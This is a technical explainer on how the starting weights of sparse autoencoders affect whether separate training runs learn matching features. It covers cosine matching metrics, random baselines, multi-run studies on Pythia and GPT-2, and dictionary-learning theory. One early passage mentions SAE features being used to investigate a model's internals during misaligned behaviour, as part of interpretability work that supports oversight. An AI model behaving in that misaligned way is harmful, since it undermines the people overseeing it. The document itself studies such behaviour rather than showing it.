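# How the initialization of sparse autoencoders affects agreement between training runs

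## What does it mean for two sparse autoencoder runs to agree?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activations of a larger one, usually a language model. It rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few directions chosen from a large learned dictionary. Single neurons in a language model are hard to interpret because they tend to respond to several unrelated things. Researchers hope that each direction in the dictionary will stand for one recognizable thing, called a feature, such as legal citations or adverbs of frequency.

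An SAE's starting weights are usually random. Two SAEs trained on the same activations from different starting weights often learn partly different dictionaries. The way a researcher chooses the starting weights (the initialization, or simply the start) can affect how much the dictionaries differ. It can also make them look alike for reasons that have little to do with the data.

Agreement between runs matters because people already use SAE features as evidence about models. Anthropic used them in the alignment assessment in its system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (2026). Peiris (2026), in *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?*, describes a similar use in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, where the features helped investigators study the model's internals during misaligned behaviour. If a feature appears in one training run but not the next, an investigator has trouble telling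 whether it comes from the model or from the run. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) also note in *Position* that someone has to work out what each feature means, and has to start again with every new SAE unless its features can be matched to the old ones.

### What an SAE computes

Take an activation vector x of d numbers and an SAE with m latents, where m is usually many times larger than d. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, give the standard ReLU form, which in shorter symbols is:

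z = ReLU(E(x − b) + c)

x̂ = Dz + b

The encoder E is a matrix with m rows and d columns, and b and c are learned offsets. ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, so z holds one non-negative activation per latent. The decoder D, with d rows and m columns, turns z back into a reconstruction x̂ of the original vector. A latent is one unit of this machinery. Row i of E is its encoder vector, which determines when it fires and how strongly; column i of D is its decoder atom, the direction it adds to the reconstruction. Training adjusts all of these to lower the loss

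L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the sum of the activations multiplied by a constant λ, and it pushes most activations to zero. A larger λ makes the code sparser but the reconstruction less accurate.

The TopK SAE gets its sparsity more directly. It keeps the k largest latent activations for each input and sets the rest to zero:

z = TopK(E(x − b)), with L = ‖x − x̂‖²

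The penalty is gone, so it no longer shrinks every positive activation towards zero, a side effect that Gao and colleagues point out. A typical research SAE on Pythia 160M, a small open language model, has d = 768 and m = 32,768.

Neither loss determines the initial values of E and D, and these values need not be independent. Transpose initialization sets the encoder to the transpose of the decoder, up to a scale, and the two can then diverge during training.

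### Matching the latents of two runs

The latents of an SAE have no natural order. Shuffling the rows of E and c, and the columns of D in the same way, doesn't change what the SAE computes. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2026) uses this to explain why two independently trained SAEs can't be compared latent by latent, since even if both had found the same features, latent 512 in one run need not correspond to latent 512 in the other. (Runs with identical starting weights are an exception, because latent 512 starts at the same place in both.) Comparing two runs therefore requires pairing up their latents first.

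The usual basis for pairing is cosine similarity, the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths:

cos(u, v) = u·v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. Paulo and Belrose had a language model describe each latent, and they give some hand-picked examples of latents paired across two runs. In a pair with a similarity of 0.97, both latents responded to adverbs of frequency such as "often". In a pair with a similarity of 0.10, one responded to abbreviated country names in Supreme Court citations and the other to small groups of characters inside longer words.

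A one-to-one matching gives every latent in the first run exactly one partner in the second. The Hungarian algorithm finds the matching with the highest total similarity, and with three latents a side one can do the same by hand. Suppose run A has the decoder atoms a1 = (1, 0, 0), a2 = (0.8, 0.6, 0) and a3 = (0, 0, 1), and run B has b1 = (0, 0.28, 0.96), b2 = (0.96, 0.28, 0) and b3 = (0, 1, 0). All six have length 1, so the cosines are just dot products:

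| | b1 | b2 | b3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a1 | 0.00 | 0.96 | 0.00 |
| a2 | 0.17 | 0.94 | 0.60 |
| a3 | 0.96 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

There are six possible one-to-one matchings. The best pairs a1 with b2, a2 with b3 and a3 with b1, for a total of 2.52 and a mean of 0.84. The second-best pairs a1 with b3 and a2 with b2 instead, and totals only 1.90. So a2 is matched with b3 at 0.60, although it is much closer to b2.

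Song and colleagues report this kind of mean as PW-MCC, but they take the absolute value of each cosine. This can only raise the score, and it counts two opposite atoms as a match even though latents with non-negative activations would push the reconstruction in opposite directions. Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Ablating Archetypes*, report one minus the mean matched cosine, so a lower score means closer agreement, and the toy example would score 0.16.

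Mean max cosine similarity (MMCS), the older measure, drops the one-to-one rule. For each atom in one run, it takes the highest cosine with any atom in the other, and averages these values. Brzozowski and Chung trace it to Conjecture's interim report *Taking Features out of Superposition with Sparse Autoencoders* (2022), which used it to compare learned dictionaries with known features in toy data and with dictionaries of other sizes. In the example, the MMCS from A to B is 0.95, because a1 and a2 can both match b2. From B to A it is 0.84, because b3 has no closer match than a2. Unless a paper averages the two directions, the result depends on which run comes first.

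With real SAEs, the two methods differ much less than in this example. Paulo and Belrose found that the vast majority of latents had the same similarity under either method. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found that the sets of latents matched under each method overlapped almost completely (0.978, where 1 means identical).

Paulo and Belrose found that some latents match closely between runs while others hardly match at all. An average can hide this split, so they report a shared-latent fraction instead. A latent counts as shared if separate matchings on encoder vectors and decoder atoms pick the same partner for it and both cosine similarities are at least 0.7. EleutherAI, the research group behind the study, justifies the cut-off in a blog post by noting that it excludes more than 99% of the latents for which the two matchings disagree.

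In the toy example, two of the three matched pairs have decoder cosines above 0.7. If matching on encoder vectors gives the same pairs, with cosines of 0.90 for a1, 0.40 for a2 and 0.55 for a3, then only a1 exceeds 0.7 for both encoder and decoder, and the shared-latent fraction is one third. The same pair of dictionaries scores 0.95, 0.84, 0.67 or 0.33 depending on the measure, so comparing papers requires knowing which measure each one used. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) reports a two-way MMCS, the fraction of latents whose best cosine exceeds 0.7, and the stricter count that also requires the encoder to agree. It also excludes latents whose own encoder and decoder vectors barely align, which changes the denominator.

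All of these describe a pair of runs. Gerasimov and colleagues wanted a number for each latent, so they trained many SAEs that differed only in their seed, picked one as the anchor, and counted in how many of the other N runs each anchor latent had a counterpart with a decoder cosine of at least 0.7. If the count for latent i is X, the estimated reappearance probability is

p̂ = X / N

Their main experiment used 96 runs, giving 95 comparisons, which keeps the standard error of each estimate to about 0.05 or less. They call a latent stable if p̂ is at least 0.95 and unstable if it is at most 0.05. Averaged over all latents, p̂ is the expected fraction with a close decoder match in a new run, so it should be higher than a shared-latent fraction for the same SAEs. The estimate depends on the runs starting independently. If all 96 had started from the same weights, a high p̂ could mean merely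 that the latent stayed near its starting point.

Two latents can add the same direction but fire on different inputs, which the cosine between their directions doesn't detect. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) therefore measures both the cosine between matched atoms and the correlation between their activations across inputs. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, compared how matched latents affect the output of image models. Li removed one latent's contribution from a layer, ran the rest of the network, and recorded how the output changed, then did the same with the latent's match from another run. A pair passed if the squared distance between the two changes was at most a quarter of the squared size of the first change. Between 12% and 70% of matched pairs passed, depending on the model, layer and SAE size.

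Li's sanity check shows that comparing decoder atoms alone can be badly misleading. Li copied an SAE, left the decoder unchanged and shuffled the encoder vectors among the latents. Every matched pair had a decoder cosine of exactly 1, but none passed. When Li fitted cosine thresholds to predict which pairs would pass, the encoder threshold was 0.71, close to the usual cut-off, but the decoder threshold was 0.96. A decoder cosine of 0.7 is therefore good evidence that two latents are related, but weak evidence that one could replace the other.

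### How much agreement chance alone produces

A similarity score should be compared with the score expected for random directions. In high dimensions this baseline is low, because random directions are nearly perpendicular. Cai, Fan and Jiang prove in *Distributions of Angles in Random Packing on Spheres* (2013) that the angles between random directions are approximately normally distributed around 90 degrees, with a spread that narrows as the dimension grows. The cosine of a random pair has a standard deviation of about 1/√d, which is 0.036 for d = 768.

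Matching, however, picks the best of many candidates. The largest of m draws from a normal distribution lies roughly √(2 ln m) standard deviations above the mean, so the best cosine between one random direction and m others is about

√(2 ln m / d)

For m = 32,768 and d = 768, √(2 ln m / d) is √(20.8 / 768), or about 0.16. Zhang (2015), in *Spherical Cap Packing Asymptotics and Rank-Extreme Detection*, derives a sharper expression, √(1 − m^(−2/(d−1))), which also gives 0.16. This expression is an upper bound however the m directions are arranged, provided that the single direction is uniformly random and independent of them. A random atom's closest match is therefore no closer in a trained dictionary than in a random one.

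The threshold of 0.7 is about 19 standard deviations above the mean for random pairs, and the odds that a given random pair reaches it are less than one in 10^100, so chance can't explain a match at that level. Chance doesn't fully explain the similarity between latents that fail to match, either. In EleutherAI's comparison, latents whose encoder and decoder matchings disagreed still had an average similarity of 0.33, twice the random floor. Presumably the latents in both dictionaries tend to point in the directions in which the activations vary most.

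The floor of 0.16 applies to directions spread evenly around the origin, and raw activations often aren't. Their mean can be far from zero, which gives them all a common component. Brzozowski and Chung grouped activations with k-means and measured the cosine between each pair of cluster centres, or centroids. The cosines averaged 0.36 for Pythia 160M and 0.30 for the image model DINOv2. After they subtracted the mean activation, both averages fell to about zero. Atoms initialized as activation vectors or centroids can therefore look similar before training unless the data is centred first.

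### What a seed controls, and what runs can share

Papers usually describe agreement as "across seeds". A seed is the number that sets a program's random number generator, and it determines whatever the program later draws from that generator. In SAE training, the seed can determine the starting weights, the order of the training data, or both.

Paulo and Belrose changed only the starting weights, and every run saw the same data in the same order. Brzozowski and Chung read the code of Song and colleagues and found the same setup. In *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) used the seed to set both the starting weights and the samples of text. They found that ordinary SAEs learned similar features under two seeds, which suggests that neither the weights nor the data made much difference. But one of their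 variants, trained only to preserve the language model's output, learned quite different features, and we can't tell from this comparison how much of the difference came from the weights and how much from the data.

Even when a paper does vary the start, it matters what the start comes from and whether each run gets its own. The two questions are independent, and together they give six cases:

| Source of the start | Each run has its own draw (independent starts) | All runs use the same draw (shared start) |
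|---|---|---|
| Noise | New random weights for every run | One set of random weights for every run |
| Data | A different sample of activations, or centroids of a different sample, for every run | The same activations or the same centroids for every run |
| Earlier SAEs | Latents from a different set of earlier runs for every run | The same selection of earlier latents for every run |

Transpose initialization has no row because it concerns how the encoder and decoder relate within a single run. A researcher can combine it with any of the six.

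The data row is the easiest to misread. Two runs that use the same 32,768 activation vectors as their first decoder atoms have a shared start, but if each run picks its own 32,768 at random from the same corpus, they have independent starts, even though both samples come from one distribution. Initializing from k-means centroids can produce a shared start unintentionally, because k-means returns the same centroids whenever it gets the same data and seed. Someone who clusters the data once and then changes only the training seed gives every run the same initial decoder. Clustering a separate sample for each run avoids this, although the two sets of centroids may still resemble each other before training begins. That resemblance comes from the data and not from anything the SAE has learned, so it is worth measuring agreement at step zero as well as at the end.

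Shared starts also occur in the noise row, but they are harder to spot there. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind's interpretability team that every SAE in Gemma Scope, the company's public collection for its Gemma 2 models, was initialized from the same seed. Another group had matched latents between SAEs on neighbouring layers of those models with good results, which Paulo and Belrose think probably depended on the shared seed. Two dictionaries with identical starting atoms have an MMCS of exactly 1 before the first training step. Inherited agreement is the part of that similarity that remains at the end of training and was not produced by training on the data.

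## How far do runs agree when each starts from its own random weights?

When two runs start from independent random weights, their decoder atoms begin nearly perpendicular to one another, so any close match at the end must have developed during training. Such runs are therefore the baseline for judging every other way of choosing the starting weights. Paulo and Belrose measured this baseline with the data and its order held fixed, as did Gerasimov and colleagues. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) did the same on four small models in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*.

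### Two runs, then nine

Paulo and Belrose trained TopK SAEs with 32,768 latents on the output of the sixth MLP in Pythia 160M. (An MLP is the part of a transformer layer that processes each token separately.) Every run used the first 8 billion tokens of the Pile, the text collection Pythia was trained on. Two of these runs shared 42% of their latents under the strict definition, which requires both encoder and decoder to match.

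An earlier blog post by EleutherAI reported that 53% of latents were shared, while the first version of Paulo and Belrose's paper, released in January 2025, reported 42%. Both used the same model, layer, number of latents and amount of training, and they defined a shared latent in nearly the same words. Neither explains the difference. The later figure is the one to use, with the caveat that an apparently identical set-up gave a result eleven points higher.

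Paulo and Belrose then added seven more runs and matched latents across all 36 pairs of runs. About 35% of latents appeared in only one of the nine runs. If every latent went unmatched in each other run at the 58% rate from the two-run comparison, only about 1% (0.58⁸) would be missing from all eight other runs. Latents must therefore differ greatly in how likely they are to recur.

The share of latents found in only one run fell slowly as the number of runs grew. A power law that levels off above zero fitted the decline significantly better than one that falls to zero. This might mean that some latents would never have a counterpart in another run, but nine runs are too few to distinguish a unique latent from a rare one. A latent with a 10% chance of appearing in any given run would be absent from all eight other runs 43% of the time.

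Two SAEs with 131,000 latents, trained on the much larger language model Llama 3 8B, shared only 30% of their latents. Paulo and Belrose found that wider SAEs overlap less on Pythia, so the width probably explains part of the drop. The model and the training text also changed, so this comparison doesn't show how much each factor contributed.

### Ninety-six runs

Gerasimov and colleagues trained their 96 TopK SAEs on GPT-2, a small language model that OpenAI released in 2019. Each SAE had 16,384 latents, at most 64 of which could fire on any token, and was trained on a billion tokens of web text. The activations came from layer 7 of the residual stream, the vector that every layer reads from and adds to.

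The mean reappearance probability was about 0.75, but few latents were close to that average. Of all latents, 52.2% were stable, meaning they had a match in at least 91 of the 95 comparisons, and 9.8% were unstable, with a match in at most four. The remaining 38% must average roughly 0.6 to give the overall mean of 0.75. Elsewhere in the paper, Gerasimov and colleagues report 44.7% stable and 8.0% unstable for what appears to be the same model, layer and dictionary size, and they don't explain the difference. The evidence therefore only supports saying that about half of the latents were stable and about a tenth were unstable.

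More training improves agreement only up to a point. Gerasimov and colleagues varied the length of training from 10 million to 10 billion tokens. The share of unstable latents fell early on, then levelled off at about 8%. Training on ten times as much data as in the main runs lowered it by less than two percentage points, from 9.8%. The stable share kept rising, but at a slowing rate. Longer training therefore seems to make moderately stable latents more reliable but does little for those that hardly ever recur.

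### Which latents recur

Latents that recur across runs tend to fire more often. In the GPT-2 runs, stable latents fired on 0.44% of tokens on average and unstable ones on 0.18%. With 64 of 16,384 latents active per token, the average across all latents is 0.39%. Paulo and Belrose found a messier pattern on Pythia. The latents that fired most often had counterparts in all eight other runs and the rarest had none, but many unmatched latents fired more often than the typical latent that matched in all eight.

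Lim and colleagues tested how well firing frequency alone predicts which latents recur. They measured the probability that a randomly chosen recurring latent ranks above a randomly chosen non-recurring one, so a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. Frequency scored 0.61 on Pythia 70M and 0.49 on GPT-2, so it predicts recurrence poorly among latents in regular use. The test excluded latents that fired fewer than 100 times in 1.3 million tokens, which removed the very rare latents for which frequency is most informative.

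A latent's contribution to the reconstruction is a much better predictor of whether it recurs in other runs, and latents that contribute more tend to recur more often. Gerasimov and colleagues removed a random set of stable latents from the SAE's reconstruction and, separately, four times as many unstable ones to compensate for their lower activity. Removing the stable latents damaged the reconstruction far more. It also worsened GPT-2's next-token predictions more when the damaged reconstruction replaced the original activations. Lim and colleagues found a similar result on Pythia 70M, where the error from switching off one latent predicted recurrence with a score of 0.80.

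Stable and unstable latents also respond to different kinds of text. Gerasimov and colleagues had a language model describe each latent, and looked at the descriptions that predicted its activity well. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of descriptions of unstable latents and 11% of those of stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4% of the unstable group and 32% of the stable group. One unstable latent responded to "Tor" at the start of words, and one stable latent responded to "so as to" and similar expressions of purpose. GPT-5 sorted 100 descriptions into the two groups with 88% accuracy from the text alone.

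But an unmatched latent can still be meaningful. Paulo and Belrose scored each latent's description by how well a language model could use it to predict which passages would activate the latent. Latents found in more runs scored higher on average, but many found in only one run also scored well. One of these, with a score of 0.91, responded to definite articles and other common words in legal language. Its closest partner in the other run had a similarity of only 0.27 and responded to punctuation and short connecting words. A single SAE will therefore probably miss some features that another run would have found, and checking which latents have good descriptions isn't enough to identify the reproducible ones.

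The best single predictor that Lim and colleagues found was crowding, the average cosine similarity between a latent's decoder atom and its ten nearest neighbours in the same SAE. It scored 0.82, and crowded latents recurred more often than isolated ones, the opposite of what they had expected. A latent in a crowded region can pass the 0.7 threshold by landing near the wrong neighbour, so they also compared when the latents fired. For stable latents, the median correlation was 0.90 with the best match in another run and at most 0.03 with the second-best. The matched latents therefore respond to the same inputs, but they may not have the same effect on the model's output.

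### Why the headline figures differ

The figures range from 30% to 75%, partly because the studies count different things:

| Study | SAEs | What counts as a match | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia 160M, 32,768 latents, 8 billion tokens | One-to-one, with encoder and decoder cosines of at least 0.7 | 42% shared between two runs |
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B, 131,000 latents | The same | 30% shared between two runs |
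| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2, 16,384 latents, 1 billion tokens | Any decoder atom with a cosine of at least 0.7 | 75% matched in an average new run; 52% in at least 91 of 95 |
| Lim and colleagues | Pythia 70M, 8,192 latents, 1 billion tokens | The same decoder rule | 64% matched in both of two other runs |
| Lim and colleagues | Pythia 160M, 12,288 latents, 1 billion tokens | The same decoder rule | 67% matched in both of two other runs |
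| Lim and colleagues | GPT-2, 12,288 latents, 500 million tokens | The same decoder rule | 57% matched in both of two other runs |

The two GPT-2 results are closer than they look. The distribution that Gerasimov and colleagues report implies that roughly 65% or slightly more of their latents would match in both of two new runs. Lim and colleagues got 57% using half as much training, a neighbouring layer and a narrower SAE.

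The gap between 42% and 75% is harder to explain. Gerasimov and colleagues also trained SAEs with 32,768 latents on a version of Pythia 160M, and 57% of those latents were stable. Since each stable latent matches in at least 95% of runs, at least 54% of the dictionary would have a match in an average new run. That is well above 42%, although the model and the number of latents are practically the same. Training length doesn't explain the difference either, because Paulo and Belrose trained on eight times as many tokens, which should have raised their figure. The most likely cause is their stricter matching rule, but the studies also used different text and took activations from different parts of the model, and nobody has applied both rules to the same set of runs.

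In all three studies, agreement between TopK SAEs fell as k rose. Lim and colleagues saw it fall from 64% at k = 64 to 56% at k = 128 and 3% at k = 256. Most latents in the k = 256 runs were dead, but even among the live ones only about 16% were stable. ReLU SAEs agree more than TopK SAEs. In the GPT-2 comparison by Gerasimov and colleagues, 81% of the latents in a ReLU SAE of similar sparsity were stable and 0.3% were unstable. However, the ReLU SAE reconstructed the activations less accurately, capturing 83% of their variance compared with 89% for TopK.

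Baselines can differ widely even for the same model and layer. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* reports results for ordinary TopK SAEs on layer 3 of Pythia 70M, where Lim and colleagues got their 64%, but with twice as many latents. Fewer than 10% of those latents had a decoder match above 0.7, and fewer than 2% passed the strict test. A researcher who proposes a new initialization therefore needs to train randomly initialized SAEs with the same recipe for comparison, because a baseline from another paper could be off by more than the effect of the new initialization. The recipe includes how the encoder and decoder relate at the start. Paulo and Belrose used transpose initialization in every run, as did Lim and colleagues.

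### Where the agreement comes from

Lim and colleagues tracked how agreement grows during training on Pythia 70M. They excluded latents that rarely fired or that matched in only one of the two other runs. Of the rest, 15% were stable after 50 million tokens and 76% after a billion. When Gerasimov and colleagues repeated their procedure on a GPT-2 with random weights, the stable share collapsed, so the SAE's design and training method don't create this agreement by themselves.

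None of the three studies reshuffled the data between runs, so every run in a study trained on the same batches in the same order. Lim and colleagues warn that this probably makes runs easier to match. Runs that differ in both initial weights and data order may therefore agree less than the runs in these studies.

When two runs use the same data, data order and settings, only their starting weights, and perhaps tiny rounding differences in the hardware, could lead them to different dictionaries. In the Pythia 160M pair, changing the starting weights left 58% of the latents without a counterpart by the strict count.

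## Why does the starting point affect which features a run learns?

If two runs differ only in their initialization but learn different features, the loss must have more than one point where training can settle.

### A loss with many minima

Gradient descent with small enough steps reaches the minimum of a convex loss from any starting point, but the SAE loss isn't convex. Halfway between any two points, a convex loss is never higher than the average of its values at those points. Suppose a trained SAE has one latent for adverbs of frequency and another for percent signs, and we swap the two latents in a copy. Both versions have the same loss. Halfway between them, the two latents have identical weights, each the average of the original pair, so neither feature has its own direction. The loss is higher there than at either end, so it can't be convex.

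Matching undoes differences in the order of the latents, but other minima differ in content. These other minima can exist because training learns the encoder and decoder together. As long as the same latents are active, the squared error is convex in either the encoder or the decoder when the other is fixed, but it isn't convex in both at once. When different latents become active, the formula for the error changes. *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) describes losses of this kind as piecewise biconvex and discusses their spurious minima, which are points where training can settle even though a better dictionary exists.

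Dictionary learning faced this difficulty long before SAEs. Researchers in that field assume that each data vector is a sum of a few atoms from an unknown dictionary, and they try to recover the atoms. Agarwal, Anandkumar and colleagues (2013) note in *Learning Sparsely Used Overcomplete Dictionaries via Alternating Minimization* that the problem is NP-hard in general, so researchers don't expect any efficient method to find the best dictionary for every dataset. Practical methods, like SAE training, improve a first guess step by step, and the result can depend on that guess.

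### How latents divide up the features

In a TopK SAE, an input changes only the latents that fire on it. Take the simplest case, with k = 1 and an encoder that always equals the decoder's transpose. A latent with atom a then fires with activation z = a·x, and a gradient step on the squared error changes the atom to

a + ηz(x − za)

where η is the step size. Training then rescales the atom to length 1. The vector x − za is the part of the input that the latent doesn't yet reconstruct. It is perpendicular to a, so adding some of it turns the atom towards x. A latent outside the top k has z = 0 and stays where it is.

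Suppose a feature has direction f, and latents A and B start 60 and 70 degrees away from it. Their cosines with f are 0.50 and 0.34, so A fires when the feature appears and B does not. With η = 0.5, five such inputs move A to 48, 34, 21, 11 and then 6 degrees from f, while B stays at 70. If another seed had started B at 55 degrees, B would have learned the feature instead.

With a single feature, the two outcomes differ only in the index of the latent that learns it, but with many features, the two runs can learn different sets of features. For example, latent A might also have started as the only latent near a rarer feature g. Once A has turned towards f, no latent responds to g strongly enough to enter the top k, so this run may never learn g. In the run where B learned f, A can still learn g.

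Latents also affect each other through the reconstruction error. Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* that once one latent reconstructs a feature, the error x − x̂ no longer contains that feature, so the error no longer pulls other latents in the same direction. This makes training efficient, because latents don't all learn the most common features. But what one latent learns early also changes what is left for the others to learn.

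Some latents are at a disadvantage before the first update. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) traces this to uneven variance in the activations. If Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations, the input to a latent with encoder vector w has variance wᵀΣw. When a few directions hold most of the variance, the few random encoder vectors that point along them produce the largest values on nearly every input and fill the top k. In an untrained SAE on Evo1, a language model for DNA, 73% of the 8,192 latents never entered the top 64 on any of 100,000 held-out inputs, even after centring. The median input variance of the latents that did fire was 2.9 times that of the latents that didn't. These figures measure dead latents at the start of training, not agreement between runs.

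Training recipes often try to revive dead latents. Gerasimov and colleagues, following Gao and colleagues, used an auxiliary loss that trains latents that have been inactive for more than 20 consecutive batches to reconstruct the error left by the active ones. About a tenth of the latents in their GPT-2 runs were still unstable, so reviving dead latents doesn't remove the dependence on the starting point.

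It is unclear how much of the disagreement comes from competition between latents. Latents should compete less in a JumpReLU SAE than in a TopK SAE, because each has its own learned threshold and can fire regardless of how strongly the others respond. Gerasimov and colleagues found that 62% of latents were stable and 3.4% unstable in a JumpReLU SAE with about 58 active latents per token, compared with 52% and 9.8% in a TopK SAE with k = 64. The two SAEs reconstructed the activations almost equally well. However, JumpReLU training also adds a sparsity penalty, which may itself make runs more alike.

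Other results fit the competition account less well. If latents disagreed mainly because they competed for k places, a larger k should raise agreement, but agreement fell as k increased in every study that varied it. A shortage of latents doesn't explain the disagreement either. When Gerasimov and colleagues increased the dictionary from 16,384 to 65,536 latents, the share of unstable latents fell from 22% to 9% at layer 4 of GPT-2 but rose from 6% to 47% at layer 7 of Pythia 160M.

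### Structure with no preferred axes

Even a training method that always found the lowest possible loss could give different dictionaries from different starts, because several dictionaries may be equally good. Suppose part of the data is spread over a plane, with no direction more common than another. Activations can't be negative, so two perpendicular atoms can represent only a quarter of the plane. Three atoms 120 degrees apart can represent all of it, whichever way the set is rotated, because every point lies between two of them and is a sum of non-negative multiples of those two.

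If we rotate all three atoms by the same angle, they still cover the plane, and the average loss doesn't change because the data is the same in every direction. This holds even though a one-step encoder can't compute the exact multiples, since its average error is the same for every rotation. The starting point therefore determines which rotation a run ends up with.

Rotating the atoms by 120 degrees gives the same three directions again, so the matched atoms of two runs can differ by at most 60 degrees. With independent starts, every difference from 0 to 60 degrees is equally likely. A cosine of 0.7 corresponds to 45.6 degrees, so the chance of a match is

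45.6 / 60 = 0.76

In about 76% of pairs of runs, all three atoms match, and in the rest none do. The mean matched cosine is about 0.83. No rotation fits the data better than any other, but a researcher could easily read these numbers as evidence for three real features.

If both runs started from the same three atoms, the match rate could be 100%, because the data would not systematically pull the atoms towards any other rotation and only sampling noise could move the two sets apart. All of the increase from 76% to 100% would be inherited agreement.

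The 76% depends on the number of atoms and dimensions. If each run had four atoms spaced 90 degrees apart, every rotation would pass the threshold of 0.7, or 45.6 degrees, because each atom would be within 45 degrees of one in the other run. Chance matches become rarer as the number of dimensions increases. A random direction has a 25% chance of falling within 45.6 degrees of a given one in a plane, 15% in three dimensions and under 1% in ten.

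### A synthetic test

Gerasimov and colleagues tested whether low-dimensional structure can make SAE latents unstable. They built artificial 32-dimensional activations from 100 known features. Eighty of the features pointed in generic directions, and the other 20 lay in one plane. Each activation was the sum of eight features, all with a coefficient of 1. They then trained TopK SAEs on these activations, using several seeds.

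The 80 generic features had a reappearance probability close to 1, and the learned atoms closely matched the true ones. The 20 features in the plane had a reappearance probability of only about 0.25, and their learned atoms matched the true ones much less closely. Even so, the subspaces that the runs learned for these 20 features were more alike than random subspaces would be. The two groups differed in the same way for other dimensions of the shared subspace and other numbers of features per activation.

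Some of the difficulty is geometric. Among any 20 directions in a plane, at least two are within 18 degrees of each other, a cosine of at least 0.95. If all 100 features were equally likely, activations would also contain an average of 1.6 features from the plane, so the SAE often receives only a sum of two or more of them.

Rotation within the plane can't be the whole explanation. If each run had learned even four evenly spaced atoms in the plane, every direction there would have had a match in every run, and the reappearance probability would have been close to 1. It was 0.25, so either very few learned atoms lay in the plane or many of them mixed directions from inside and outside it.

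Unlike the evenly filled plane, the synthetic data has 20 real features and contains enough information to find them. Gerasimov and colleagues selected activations on which exactly one unstable latent fired. They added that latent's contribution back to the reconstruction error, which gave an estimate of the single feature the latent had stood in for. They then clustered these estimates into 20 groups and replaced the unstable atoms with the cluster centres, which brought the atoms much closer to the true features. But when they froze the new atoms and retrained the encoder, the reconstruction didn't improve. This suggests that the reconstruction loss barely favoured the true features over the ones the SAE had learned.

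Real unstable atoms show a weaker version of the same pattern. In the GPT-2 runs, Gerasimov and colleagues measured effective rank, roughly the number of dimensions over which a set of vectors spreads. It was 59% to 65% of the 768 dimensions for unstable atoms and about 80% for equally large sets of stable ones. The main directions of the unstable atoms in one run also described the unstable atoms of other runs well. Runs therefore seem to use different atoms to describe a shared region.

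However, that region is very large, with about 450 to 500 dimensions. A random subspace with 450 of the 768 dimensions would already capture 59% of the squared length of a random vector, so overlap between subspaces this large is weaker evidence than overlap between planes. Gerasimov and colleagues also say that their results don't prove that every unstable latent arises this way.

### How close a start has to be

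The best-known theoretical results on when dictionary learning recovers the true atoms require a good initial dictionary. They concern alternating minimization, which estimates the coefficients for the current dictionary, updates the dictionary to suit those coefficients, and repeats. SAE training is similar, except that a trained encoder supplies the coefficients.

Arora, Ge and colleagues (2015), in *Simple, Efficient, and Neural Algorithms for Sparse Coding*, assume that the true atoms are nearly perpendicular and that each data vector uses only a few of them. After suitable reordering and sign changes, each starting atom must satisfy

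‖aᵢ − aᵢ*‖ ≤ c / log d

where aᵢ* is the true atom and c is a small constant. With d = 768 and c as large as 1, the limit is a distance of 0.15, or a cosine of about 0.99. The best of 32,768 random atoms would have a cosine of only about 0.16 with a given true atom, which is far outside the limit.

The closeness matters because the method first estimates which atoms each data vector contains. It takes the dot product of the vector with every current atom and keeps the atoms whose dot products are large. If the current atoms are close enough to the true ones, this almost always selects the right atoms with the right signs. Each update then shrinks the error in the atoms by a constant factor until it reaches a small floor. From a poor start, the method may select the wrong atoms, and the proof no longer guarantees that the updates help.

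Agarwal and colleagues require an even closer start. If each data vector contains s atoms, every starting atom must be within

1 / (2592 s²)

of its target, again up to sign. For s = 3, that is about 0.00004. They describe the region around the true dictionary from which their method succeeds as its "basin of attraction".

Both papers use the data to reach this region. Agarwal and colleagues use earlier methods that look for groups of samples sharing an atom and estimate the atom from each group. Arora and colleagues pick two samples, u and v, and give every other sample y the weight (y·u)(y·v). If u and v share exactly one atom, samples containing it tend to get large weights, and the leading direction of the weighted data is close to that atom. The method keeps this direction only if it is much stronger than the second-strongest one and isn't close to a direction already found. It repeats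 this with new pairs until it has the whole dictionary. Arora and colleagues prove that with enough samples the result almost always meets their closeness condition.

These conditions are sufficient but probably much stricter than necessary. In one simulation by Agarwal and colleagues, with 200 atoms in 100 dimensions and three atoms per sample, the data-based first stage left an error of 0.56, which corresponds to a cosine of 0.83. Alternating minimization then reduced the error to 0.000001, even though the starting error was more than 10,000 times what the theorem allows. The first stage still gave a much closer start than a random one, which would have had an error of about 0.99.

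Arora and colleagues report that starting from random atoms or randomly chosen data samples also often works, though they don't know how to analyse these starting points. *Simple Alternating Minimization Provably Solves Complete Dictionary Learning* (2022) reports that specially designed starting points are hard to use on very large problems, and that a simple warm-up procedure performed about as well in practice.

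The theorems don't cover typical SAEs, which have too many active latents per token. Ignoring constants, Agarwal and colleagues allow about d^(1/6) atoms per data vector, and Arora and colleagues allow about √d / log d. For d = 768, these limits are roughly three and four atoms, while the main GPT-2 SAEs have 64 active latents per token.

### When a random start is enough

Chen and colleagues prove that a simplified SAE can recover the true features when it starts from random weights. Each latent uses one weight vector for both encoder and decoder, its bias stays fixed, and the true features are assumed to be random directions. With enough latents, every feature has at least one latent that by chance starts out clearly better aligned with it than with any other feature. Training then turns that latent almost exactly onto the feature within a small number of steps. Unlike the classical theorems,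 this result doesn't require the latent to start close to the feature in absolute terms.

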